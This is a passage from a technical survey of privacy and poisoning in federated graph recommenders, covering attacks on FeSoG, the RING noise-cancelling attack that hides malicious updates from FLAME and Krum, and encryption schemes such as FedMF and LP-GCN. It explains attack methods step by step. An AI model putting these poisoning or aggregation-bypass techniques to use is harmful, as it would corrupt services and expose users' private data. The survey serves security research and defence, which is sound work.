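In the first mode, a malicious client invents embeddings for its pseudo items. In each round, it does the following:

1. It downloads the current model and gives its pseudo items random embeddings.
2. It keeps the rest of the model fixed and adjusts these embeddings to make its own training error as large as possible.
3. It trains on its real ratings and the false items as an honest client would, then clips its gradients, adds noise and uploads the result.

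Suppose a malicious client's final embedding is (1.65, 0.7), the same as Ana's in the FeSoG example, and one of its pseudo items is film S, with embedding (1, 1). An honest client would predict 2.35 stars, make up a rating of 2 and get an error of −0.35. If the attacker changes S's embedding to (5, 3) and keeps the rating at 2, the prediction becomes 10.35 and the error −8.35. Leaving out constants, the gradient row for S changes from (−0.58, −0.25) to (−13.8, −5.8).

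Clipping each number at FeSoG's limit of 0.3 turns these rows into (−0.3, −0.25) and (−0.3, −0.3). The malicious row now looks much like the honest one, but it has little more effect than the honest one in a single round, so the damage has to build up over many rounds. This fits the published training curves, in which the attacked and unattacked models start out almost equally accurate and the gap gradually widens.

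The example keeps the made-up rating at 2 while the embedding changes. If the client rounded each new prediction to get a new rating, the error on a false item could not exceed 0.5. The paper doesn't specify when the client sets the rating, but the attack works only if the rating stays fixed.

### Errors under four defences

Arazzi and colleagues made 30% of the clients malicious and let each client use up to ten pseudo items. The table gives the root mean square error followed by the mean absolute error.

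| Attack | Rule at the server | FilmTrust | Ciao | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain average | 2.08 / 1.56 | 2.18 / 1.55 | 1.79 / 1.35 |
| Random embeddings | Plain average | 2.06 / 1.57 | 2.20 / 1.59 | 1.78 / 1.36 |
| Trained embeddings | FoolsGold | 3.21 / 2.69 | 3.07 / 2.45 | 2.79 / 2.51 |
| Trained embeddings | FLAME | 3.01 / 2.30 | 3.05 / 2.45 | 2.69 / 2.34 |
| Trained embeddings | Krum | 3.03 / 2.44 | 3.02 / 2.42 | 2.71 / 2.35 |
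| Trained embeddings | Trimmed mean | 3.23 / 2.60 | 3.00 / 2.42 | 2.66 / 2.31 |

Averaged over the four rules, the root mean square error rose by 39–51% and the mean absolute error by 57–76%. Random embeddings had almost no effect, so the damage depends on training the false embeddings.

The table has no result for the trained embeddings under a plain average, so it doesn't show whether the four rules reduced the damage. The rules probably didn't cause the damage, because in tests of the second mode, which used the same rules, the overall error stayed within 2% of the unattacked model's.

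That result is surprising for Krum, which badly reduced accuracy in other recommenders. This model may have had little accuracy to lose. Its error on Ciao was 2.18 before any attack, higher than in FeSoG's original tests and worse than always guessing three stars.

The attack also used a far larger share of fake clients than the promotion attacks on simpler recommenders, some of which needed 0.1% or less. Arazzi and colleagues tested shares from 10% to 50%, and the error rose slowly with the share, in places hardly at all. Even 10% is about 730 accounts on Ciao and 1,800 on Epinions. They didn't test shares between 0% and 10%, so we can't tell how few accounts would be enough.

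### Whether pseudo items are to blame

To show that pseudo items create a new weakness, Arazzi and colleagues compare their attack with an older one, Little Is Enough, in which malicious clients shift their updates as far from the average as statistical checks are likely to allow. The older attack raised the error by at most 10.2%. However, they ran it only on a version of FeSoG without pseudo items, so the two results differ in both the attack and the system.

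A fair comparison would run both attacks on both versions. Without pseudo items, a malicious client could still claim to have rated any items it chose and train on false embeddings for them, and the server couldn't check that claim either. The experiments therefore show that malicious clients can disrupt FeSoG, but not that pseudo items make this easier.

The version without pseudo items also differs from the original system. Its error on Epinions was 2.17, and adding pseudo items lowered the error to 1.79, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that adding them raised it.

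### Whether honest clients spread the damage

Arazzi and colleagues also claim that the attack has a domino effect, in which honest clients in later rounds draw the poisoned items as their own pseudo items, train on them and unknowingly pass on the damage. They describe clients as drawing these items from their neighbours in the social graph. In FeSoG, however, clients draw pseudo items at random from all the items their user hasn't rated, and a client can't determine which items its user's friends have rated.

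How fast the damage could spread depends on which items a client draws from. On Ciao, a user has about 15 friends with 39 ratings each, or about 590 items if none overlap. A client that draws ten of these has a 1.7% chance of including any given one. If it draws ten from the full catalogue of 104,975 items, the chance is about 0.01%, roughly 180 times smaller.

Suppose the server picks 128 clients per round, 38 of them malicious, and each client uses ten pseudo items. The malicious clients poison about 380 items. In the next round, the 90 honest clients draw 900 pseudo items from the whole catalogue, and only about three of those are newly poisoned. On FilmTrust, which has 1,957 items, about 160 would be.

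The root mean square error rose by about half on both FilmTrust and Epinions, although Epinions has over 130 times as many items. If the damage came mostly from honest clients drawing poisoned items, FilmTrust should have suffered much more. The comparison is inconclusive because training on Epinions lasted roughly ten times as many steps, which gave the damage more time to spread. But raising the number of pseudo items from 10 to 100 also made little difference, although it should have made those draws much more frequent.

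FeSoG's sampling helps to preserve the poison more than to spread it, because an honest client that draws a poisoned item changes it only slightly. Suppose the poisoned embedding gives Carla a predicted rating of 9.3 stars. Unless the software limits ratings to the scale, her client trains towards a made-up rating of 9. This doesn't repair the embedding, but the error is only 0.3, so it doesn't do much further harm.

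A simpler explanation is that malicious clients damage the network's weights directly. Every client uploads gradients for these weights and uses the weights to make predictions, so the damage would reach everyone even if honest clients did nothing to spread it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could stop only the honest clients from using pseudo items and measure how much damage remains. The official code for *Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning* is public, which should make this test easier.

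### Choosing one user's ratings

In the second mode, the malicious clients agree on a target user, some items that user hasn't rated and the ratings they want the system to predict. Each then trains on two sets of errors at once:

loss = √( [ Σ (own rating − own prediction)² + Σ (chosen rating − prediction for the target user)² ] / number of items )

The first sum covers the items in the client's own data, which keeps the rest of the model accurate. The second covers the target items, which take the place of pseudo items. (The printed formula omits the squares, presumably by mistake.)

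FeSoG makes this possible because every client downloads every user's embedding. Suppose the attackers want Ana to see 5 stars for film T. In the shared table, her embedding is (2, 0) and T's is (0.5, 0.5), so the prediction from the table is 1 star. The gradient for T points along Ana's embedding, so training raises the first number in T's embedding. Once T's embedding reaches (2.5, 0.5), the prediction is 5 stars.

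Ana's device would instead use her final embedding, (1.65, 0.7), which gives T about 4.5 stars. The attackers can't calculate this exactly because they don't have her list of films and friends, but their estimate is close in this example. The paper doesn't specify which of the two embeddings its success measure uses.

The change also affects other people. Ben's embedding in the table is (1, 2), so his predicted rating for T rises from 1.5 to 3.5 stars. The malicious clients can also change Ana's row, which would affect her ratings for other films instead.

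### A success rate based on 30 predictions

For each dataset, Arazzi and colleagues picked one target user and ten items at random. They counted an item as a success if the predicted rating differed from the chosen rating by less than the model's typical error on ordinary ratings.

| | FilmTrust | Ciao | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Attack, under each of the four rules | 80% | 100% | 100% |

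The 93% average in the paper's abstract therefore comes from 28 successful predictions out of 30, for three users. The results don't show how success varies between users, for example between those with few ratings and those with many. The paper also doesn't report the share of malicious clients for this experiment.

The measure is lenient because the model is so inaccurate. Its typical error on Ciao is about 2.2 stars, so a prediction of 2.9 would count as a success even if the attackers wanted 5.

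In a second, stricter test, Arazzi and colleagues trained the model without an attack, then tried to push the ten items with the lowest predicted ratings for a target user above a threshold and the ten with the highest below another. On Ciao and Epinions, the attack succeeded at every threshold, including 90% of the maximum rating (4.5 stars) and 10% (0.5 stars, below the lowest possible rating). On FilmTrust, the success rate fell to 30% at these two extremes. The test was a simulation on the same public datasets, although the paper describes it as a test on a real-life recommender.

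Arazzi and colleagues suggest that the attack did less damage on FilmTrust because the dataset has fewer items, so honest clients sample each one more often and partly overwrite the attack. This conflicts with their account of the first mode, in which honest clients spread the damage by sampling poisoned items. A more likely reason is that clients with real ratings for an item pull it back towards those ratings, and an average FilmTrust item has about ten real ratings, compared with three on the other datasets.

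The overall error hardly changed during the attack, which the paper presents as evidence that the attack leaves other predictions intact. But ten random items account for only about five of the roughly 57,000 ratings in the Ciao test set, so the predictions for those items could be wrong for every user without visibly changing the overall error. Researchers would have to measure other users' predictions for the same ten items to show that the attack affects only its target.

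### Noise as cover

Arazzi and colleagues argue that FeSoG's clipping and noise help malicious updates pass as honest ones. At the settings in FeSoG's published algorithm, noise pushes an honest client's value from the clipping limit of 0.3 to above 0.6 about once in 40 times. A server therefore can't reject every value above the limit without also rejecting honest updates. They don't measure how much the noise helps the attack, since they report no experiment without it.

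Stronger evidence comes from image and text models. Other researchers had proposed privacy noise as a defence against poisoning because it weakens malicious updates as well as honest ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that the noise can also hide malicious updates from the server's defences. In their attack, malicious clients tried to make a model misread any image with a white square in one corner.

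In an attack called RING, the malicious clients add noise that makes each upload look noisy but cancels out when the server combines their updates. Each client draws a random number and subtracts the group's average to get its noise. If three clients draw 4, −1 and 3, the average is 2, so they add 2, −3 and 1, which sum to zero.

The table shows results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 20% malicious clients and ε = 5. Honest clients always add ordinary noise.

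| Noise added by malicious clients | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLAME | Malicious updates FLAME kept | Honest updates FLAME kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11% | 2% | 70% |
| Ordinary privacy noise | 97% | 69% | 37% | 59% |
| Noise that cancels out | 100% | 100% | 92% | 44% |

FLAME filtered out nearly all the malicious updates when they had no noise, but it kept more malicious updates than honest ones when they carried noise that cancelled out. Across four datasets and six defences, RING's average success rate was 90.3%, compared with 57.5% for attacks with ordinary noise and 51.9% for attacks without noise. Even without noise, Krum kept 98% of the malicious updates on MNIST.

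The attack is harder to hide when privacy is weaker, because honest clients add less noise. At ε = 10, RING's success rate on MNIST fell to 11% under FLAME and 14% under Krum, close to chance for ten digits. The attack also needs several malicious clients in the same round. With only two, their noise is exactly opposite, and MESAS, one of the six defences, removed 95% of their updates on MNIST.

Li and colleagues found no remedy without a serious drawback. When the server added its own noise, the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 42%, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 88% to 11%.

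The attack was not tested on a recommender, where each client changes only some of the rows. For the noise to cancel in a recommender, malicious clients would have to upload the same rows and report the same number of ratings. In FeSoG, they could do both by agreeing on their pseudo items in advance.

### Why stronger privacy can give fake users more influence

Some privacy methods also give a single false message more influence. *Devil's Hand* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which users send noisy personal features to a server, which trains a graph network on them. The attacker creates fake users, persuades real users to accept them as friends and sends the most extreme values the privacy method allows.

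In one such method, a user with a feature x between −1 and 1 sends only a plus or a minus, chosen at random with odds that depend on x. The server reads the message as B or −B, where

B = (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)

This makes the average over many honest messages correct. At ε = 4, B is about 1.04, so a fake user who always sends a plus counts about as much as an honest user with the highest possible value. At ε = 1, B is 2.2, and at ε = 0.1 it is 20. Honest users' messages are just as large, but their random errors tend to cancel, while the fake ones all push in the same direction. The server can't reject a fake message for being out of range, because an honest user could have sent the same value.

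He and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets with three privacy methods and three types of graph network. The attack made the models less accurate, and the defences they tried had only limited effect. The results don't carry over directly to FeSoG because the systems they tested send features instead of gradients. FeSoG's Laplace noise also has no fixed output range, and its server doesn't scale up what it receives.

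### Other recommenders and a possible repair

Arazzi and colleagues suggest that their attack would also work on FedGNN and two other federated recommenders, FedRec and FR-FMSS, but they didn't test this. A malicious FedGNN client could upload crafted rows for its decoys, but honest clients generate random gradients for their decoys and never use the decoys' embeddings. Drawing a poisoned item as a decoy therefore wouldn't make them spread the damage, so at least this part of the attack wouldn't transfer.

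FeSoG's server could make the second mode harder by accepting changes to a user's row only from that user's own client. Fake clients could then no longer change Ana's row. Honest clients could also stop uploading gradients for friends' rows, so the rows they upload would no longer reveal who a user's friends are. This repair is untested. Embeddings of people who rarely take part would go out of date, and attackers could still change the target items' rows, as in the example with film T.

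## 2020–2026: encrypting the updates and the graph

Noise makes a recommender less accurate, and decoys stop working once a server compares several uploads. Encryption can avoid both problems by letting the server combine updates it can't read. FedMF, published in a journal in 2020, did this for matrix factorisation in response to the rating leak found in 2019. Later systems extended the idea to graph networks, where participants also have to average embeddings they aren't supposed to see.

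### FedMF adds gradients without reading them

FedMF uses Paillier encryption. Anyone with the public key can encrypt numbers and add the ciphertexts, but reading them takes a secret key. In the protocol that Chai and colleagues designed:

1. One client creates both keys. It sends the public key to everyone and the secret key to the other clients, but not to the server.
2. The server encrypts the starting item table.
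3. A client downloads the table, decrypts it, trains on its user's ratings and uploads the encrypted gradients.
4. The server subtracts these gradients from the table, still in encrypted form, and offers the result for download.

The model comes out the same as it would without encryption.

Paillier encryption is randomised, so the server can't identify unrated items by looking for encrypted zeros. But the client must send each ciphertext with the index of the row to subtract it from, so it still has to send a row for every item to hide which ones its user has rated.

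Chai and colleagues measured running time by simulating 610 MovieLens users on one six-core computer, with embeddings of 100 numbers. The table gives the time in seconds for one pass over all users.

| Films | Rated rows only | All rows |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34 | 91 |
| 640 | 178 | 1,479 |
| 2,560 | 335 | 5,786 |

With 2,560 films, hiding the lists took 17 times as long, about 1.6 hours per pass. The time for full tables grew roughly in proportion to the number of films, so all 9,724 films in the dataset would take about six hours per pass. The server's calculations took about 95% of the time.

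The uploads are also large. With the 1,024-bit key in these tests, each encrypted number takes 256 bytes instead of four, and the longer keys that current standards require would at least double that. Secure aggregation produces much smaller uploads, because a number with a random mask takes no more space than the original. The next table gives the upload size for an average client, calculated for embeddings of 64 numbers.

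| Upload | MovieLens-1M | Epinions |
|---|---|---|
| Rated rows, unprotected | 42 KB | 11 KB |
| Full table, masked | 0.95 MB | 67 MB |
| Full table, Paillier | 61 MB | 4.3 GB |

Packing several numbers into each ciphertext would shrink the last row considerably.

Masking also requires each client to upload the full table. If Ana adds a mask to her row for film P and Ben, who hasn't rated P, sends nothing for it, her mask stays in the sum and corrupts it. The masking algorithm that Yang and colleagues published has this problem because its clients upload only the rows for items they have rated.

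FedMF's main weakness is that every client has the secret key. The company that runs the server could register one account, obtain the key and decrypt everyone's uploads. Chai and colleagues assumed that all users were honest and left collusion to future work.

A fake client could also work out Ana's exact gradients by subtraction, much as in the attack that Gao and colleagues described in 2020. In the published protocol, the server updates the table after each upload, so the client could download the table just before and just after Ana's upload and compare the two. The server could prevent this by combining many uploads before it releases a new table.

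### Downloading a row in secret

A FedMF client also has to download the whole table, because requesting particular rows would reveal the same list. *SecEmb* (2025) avoids this download by using two servers that each hold a copy of the table.

Suppose the table contains only films P, Q and R, with embeddings (2, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 1.5), and Ana's client needs the embedding of Q. It writes the request as (0, 1, 0) and splits it into two random-looking lists that add up to it, (5, −3, 8) and (−5, 4, −8). Each server multiplies every film's embedding by the corresponding number in its list and adds the results. One returns (15, 6) and the other (−14, −4). The client adds these to get (1, 2), the embedding of Q.

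These lists would be long for a large catalogue, so *SecEmb* uses function secret sharing, which replaces each list with a short key from which a server can compute the list's numbers. The servers must not pool their keys, or they could reconstruct the request. The client sends one pair of keys for each rated item, so each server can tell how many items the user rated unless the client adds dummy requests.

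The download is small, but each server must go through the whole table for every request. For an average Epinions user with 42 ratings, each server goes through about 11 million rows. Pham and colleagues think private retrieval requires too much computation for large-scale use.

### LP-GCN reproduces centralised training

FedMF's server only has to add gradients. A graph network also has to average the embeddings of neighbours, which are on other people's devices. FedGNN passes some of these embeddings on but rarely refreshes them, so its results differ from those of centralised training. *GNN4FR* (2023) proposed a lossless framework, meaning one that matches the centralised result exactly. LP-GCN (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) has the same aim.

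To see what an exact match requires, take Ana, who has rated P and Q, and Ben, who has rated Q and R. Film Q has two users, and each of them has two films, so LightGCN gives each link a weight of 1/√(2 × 2), or one half. After one layer, Q's embedding is

½ × (2, 0) + ½ × (1, 2) = (1.5, 1)

Ana's device has the first embedding but needs Ben's for the second.

In LP-GCN, the clients share a key that the server doesn't have. They encrypt their item identifiers with it, so the server can connect clients that have items in common without being able to identify the items. They also encrypt their user embeddings, which the server passes to the connected clients. To match centralised training, clients need their neighbours' up-to-date embeddings for every layer in every iteration, and they have to propagate the effects of prediction errors back along the same links.

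The accuracy was identical to that of LightGCN+, a centralised variant of LightGCN. Neighbours' embeddings averaged 19.8 to 33.5 kilobytes per client in each iteration, far less than FeSoG's download of complete tables. Traffic may be much heavier than average for the most connected users, and these figures don't include other messages.

A federated system can match the centralised model exactly and still leak information. If the server connects clients by matching equal ciphertexts, it can see which clients share items and how many users each hidden item has. It could compare these counts with the items' public popularity, as with FedPerGNN's encrypted identifiers. The amount of data each client receives also roughly indicates how many neighbours it has.

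Every LP-GCN client has the key, so one client working with the server would be enough to expose the item identifiers and user embeddings. As with FedMF, the server's operator could register an account to act as that client. Wu, Pan and colleagues, who assume that all participants are honest but curious, nevertheless argue that LP-GCN resists collusion.

### P4GCN combines one company's ratings with another's social links

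P4GCN, also from 2024, is for two companies with the same users. One runs a recommender and has the ratings, while the other runs a social network and has the friendships. For each user, the recommender wants a weighted average of that user's embedding and their friends' embeddings. For all users together, this is

Y = L X W

where X is the recommender's table of user embeddings, L contains the weights of the social links, and W is a matrix that the social network keeps. Wang and colleagues call their method sandwich encryption because one company's table lies between two that belong to the other.

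Suppose Ana and Ben are each other's only friends. If we leave out W, Ana's result is half of her own embedding plus half of Ben's, or (1.5, 1). The recommender encrypts both embeddings with its own Paillier key and sends them to the social network, which does the multiplication and addition on the ciphertexts, adds noise and returns the result for the recommender to decrypt. The social network can't read the embeddings because only the recommender can decrypt them, and it does the calculation without sending the recommender its list of friends.

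The noise is necessary because the recommender already has the embeddings. If Ana had no friends, her result would be (2, 0), so an exact answer of (1.5, 1) would reveal the friendship. Keeping W secret doesn't fully prevent this, because if Ana's embedding were (0, 0), her result would be zero without friends, whatever W was, and would normally be nonzero with one.

The table shows root mean square errors. ε is the privacy budget for the whole of training.

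| Dataset | ε | Best model without social links | P4GCN | P4GCN without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 15 | 0.7960 | 0.7929 | 0.7905 |
| CiaoDVD | 10 | 1.1076 | 1.0776 | 1.0803 |
| Douban | 10 | 0.7892 | 0.7672 | 0.7670 |
| Epinions | 3 | 1.0746 | 1.0744 | 1.0642 |

Social links lowered the error by almost 3% on CiaoDVD and Douban and by 0.4% on FilmTrust. On Epinions, which had the strictest privacy budget, the noise removed nearly all of a possible 1% reduction. Wang and colleagues also ran FeSoG with and without its social links, a comparison missing from the original FeSoG paper. The links helped slightly on three datasets and not at all on FilmTrust.

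Training took between 22 and 716 gigabytes of traffic, which two companies could manage but phones could not.

The stated privacy budget understates the privacy loss. It is the largest loss for any one user, but a mutual friendship affects both people's results, so the basic accounting rule would at least double it. The protection also depends on the recommender's honesty, because the noise is scaled to a maximum embedding length that the recommender has to enforce before encrypting. A dishonest recommender could send embeddings 1,000 times longer than the limit, which would make the noise negligible in comparison. The social network couldn't detect this because it sees only ciphertexts. Wang and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that both companies follow the protocol.

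Information also leaks to the social network, which can estimate how active each user is on the other service. The companies train on batches of ratings, and the social network has to know which users are in each batch. Users with many ratings appear more often.

### Garland checks the servers

LP-GCN and P4GCN both assume that the participants follow the protocol. *Garland* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for the servers. It argues that most earlier systems rely on a trusted server to find neighbours, and that they protect the items but neglect the relationships between users. A server that can't read an item's identifier may still learn that Ana and Ben have that item in common.

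Garland hides these relationships with a secret-shared shuffle. Secret sharing splits a number into pieces that add up to it, such as 9 and −5 for 4, and gives each server only one piece. In a typical shuffle, the servers take turns rearranging all the clients' records and replacing the pieces with new ones that have the same sums. No server knows the complete rearrangement, so none can trace a record in the final list back to a client.

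In Garland, clients encrypt their data with three salts before the shuffle, which reduces communication. Users then control how neighbour information is passed on. The system combines training updates through secret sharing.

Integrity checks are meant to catch a server that alters the data. A common check attaches a tag to each value, calculated by multiplying the value by a secret number. If the secret number is 7, the value 4 has the tag 28. A server that changes the value to 5 would also have to change the tag to 35, but it can't work out the right change without knowing the secret number.

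Hu and colleagues report that Garland outperformed existing systems on four datasets. As with any secret sharing, the protection fails if enough servers combine their pieces. The checks also can't verify that a client's data is true. Unless the rules for passing on neighbours prevent it, a fake client could claim to have rated a film and receive information about people who really had, as in the attack on FedPerGNN's exchange.

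### When a sum exposes one user

Secure aggregation hides an individual update only if several people contribute to each number in the sum, and in a recommender they often don't. In the earlier calculation for Epinions, with 100 clients in a round, the change to an average item's row nearly always comes from one person.

The server can also choose overlapping groups. If it obtains the sum of the updates from Ana and 99 other users, and then the sum from those 99 alone, it can subtract the second from the first to get Ana's update, provided the model and the other users' updates haven't changed.

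A malicious server can also send different models to different clients. The RAIFLE attack works similarly by altering item features, and Pham and colleagues describe earlier attacks that alter the model's weights to bypass secure aggregation.

Some graph networks may be especially exposed to such an attack. In the general formula for a layer, the client multiplies both the user's own embedding and the average of the neighbours' embeddings by a matrix W. If the server sets W to zero, the user's final embedding is normally zero as well. The gradient for an item has two parts, one proportional to that final embedding and the other to W, so all the client's item gradients are then zero. The server could send the real W to Ana and zeros to everyone else, so that the item gradients in the sum would come only from her.

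Using very small values instead of zeros would work almost as well and be less obvious. A plain dot-product recommender isn't open to this attack, because the user's private embedding doesn't pass through W. LightGCN has no W either. This result is calculated from the formulas, and nobody appears to have tested it on a recommender.

Clients could protect themselves by comparing hashes (short fingerprints) of the models they received and refusing to upload if the hashes differ. Pham and colleagues point out that this is harder for item features, because different users may receive different items. The comparison also fails if the server makes the same harmful change for everyone.

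A server can defeat the comparison by using fake clients. Suppose it picks Ana and 99 accounts that it controls, and sends all of them the same model. It knows the other 99 updates, so it can subtract them from the sum to recover Ana's.

Ana's own noise would still protect her, but it may be weak. Some systems divide the noise among the clients so that only the sum has the full amount. With 100 clients, each adds noise with a tenth of the required standard deviation. If the other 99 are fake and add none, Ana's update has only that much noise. To prevent this, someone other than the server would have to check that accounts belong to real people, or clients would need a way to verify that the selection was random.

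### Checking updates that the server can't read

Encryption also protects malicious clients, because the server can't read their updates. In FedMF, a fake client can decrypt the item table and see that film R's embedding is (1, 1.5). To change the embedding to (15, 10), the client uploads an encrypted gradient of (−14, −8.5). The server subtracts this gradient, and the attack succeeds in one step.

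*Robust Federated Recommendation System* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) argues that monitoring clients' gradients is the key to detecting malicious clients. A server that sees only ciphertexts or the sum of clients' gradients can't do this, so a system that needs both privacy and robustness has to detect malicious clients another way.

In FastPFRec, the graph recommender by Yan and colleagues, intermediaries called trusted nodes, rather than the server, check clients' updates for outliers. Each client sends its noisy parameters to a node, which compares its group's parameters with the shared model and sends the server only the group's average. The server can't tell which client an update came from, but the node can, and only the noise protects the update from the node. In the published pseudocode, a node discards the whole group's average if the group fails the check, so fake clients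 could block honest ones by failing on purpose.

A second option is a range proof, which lets a client show that its hidden numbers lie within set limits without revealing the numbers. To prove that a number is between 0 and 255, for example, the client can commit cryptographically to the number's eight binary digits and prove that each is either 0 or 1. Range proofs work well for limiting the size of updates, because each client can prove its own compliance without anyone having to compare updates.

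Such limits help but don't stop every attack. In one set of tests from Zhang and colleagues' study of sparse aggregation, 10% of the clients were malicious and tried to damage recommendations on MovieLens-100K. The share of users whose held-out film appeared in their top ten fell by 72% with plain averaging, 80% with the median and 20% with a limit on each update's length. With 15% malicious clients, the drop under the length limit grew to 36%. A proof also can't stop an attacker who stays within the limits and moves an item's row a little in each round.

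Range proofs for a full item table would take a lot of computation. With 64 numbers per embedding, an Epinions table has 16.7 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at eight bits per number. Some kinds of proof are short, but the client generally still has to process every bit.

Privacy noise makes the limits less effective, as it does in FeSoG. In an average FedGNN upload on MovieLens-1M, the largest noise value would typically be about 2.5. The server would have to accept values that large, so a fake client could send values 25 times FedGNN's clipping limit. To prevent this, clients would have to prove separately that they had clipped their gradients and generated the noise correctly.

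The third option is to run the robust rule itself on hidden updates. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for general federated learning by clustering the updates without revealing them. Its accuracy was on average within about 0.8% of plain averaging without an attack. Attacks succeeded in about 0–5% of cases, even when designed specifically against this defence. Optimisations cut its communication by 67–89% and its running time by 66–69% compared with an unoptimised version of the same method.

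Clustering would be harder to use in a recommender. Comparing every pair of updates from 128 clients takes 8,128 comparisons, which with full Epinions tables means about 136 billion multiplications on hidden numbers per round. Even if the cryptography worked perfectly, the rule, like FLAME, could reject many honest users with unusual tastes.

Taking the median for each item separately avoids that problem, but the zeros in full tables would again make nearly every median zero. The protocol would have to exclude those zeros without revealing which clients sent them. There appears to be no published test of range proofs or of a robust rule on encrypted updates in a federated graph recommender.
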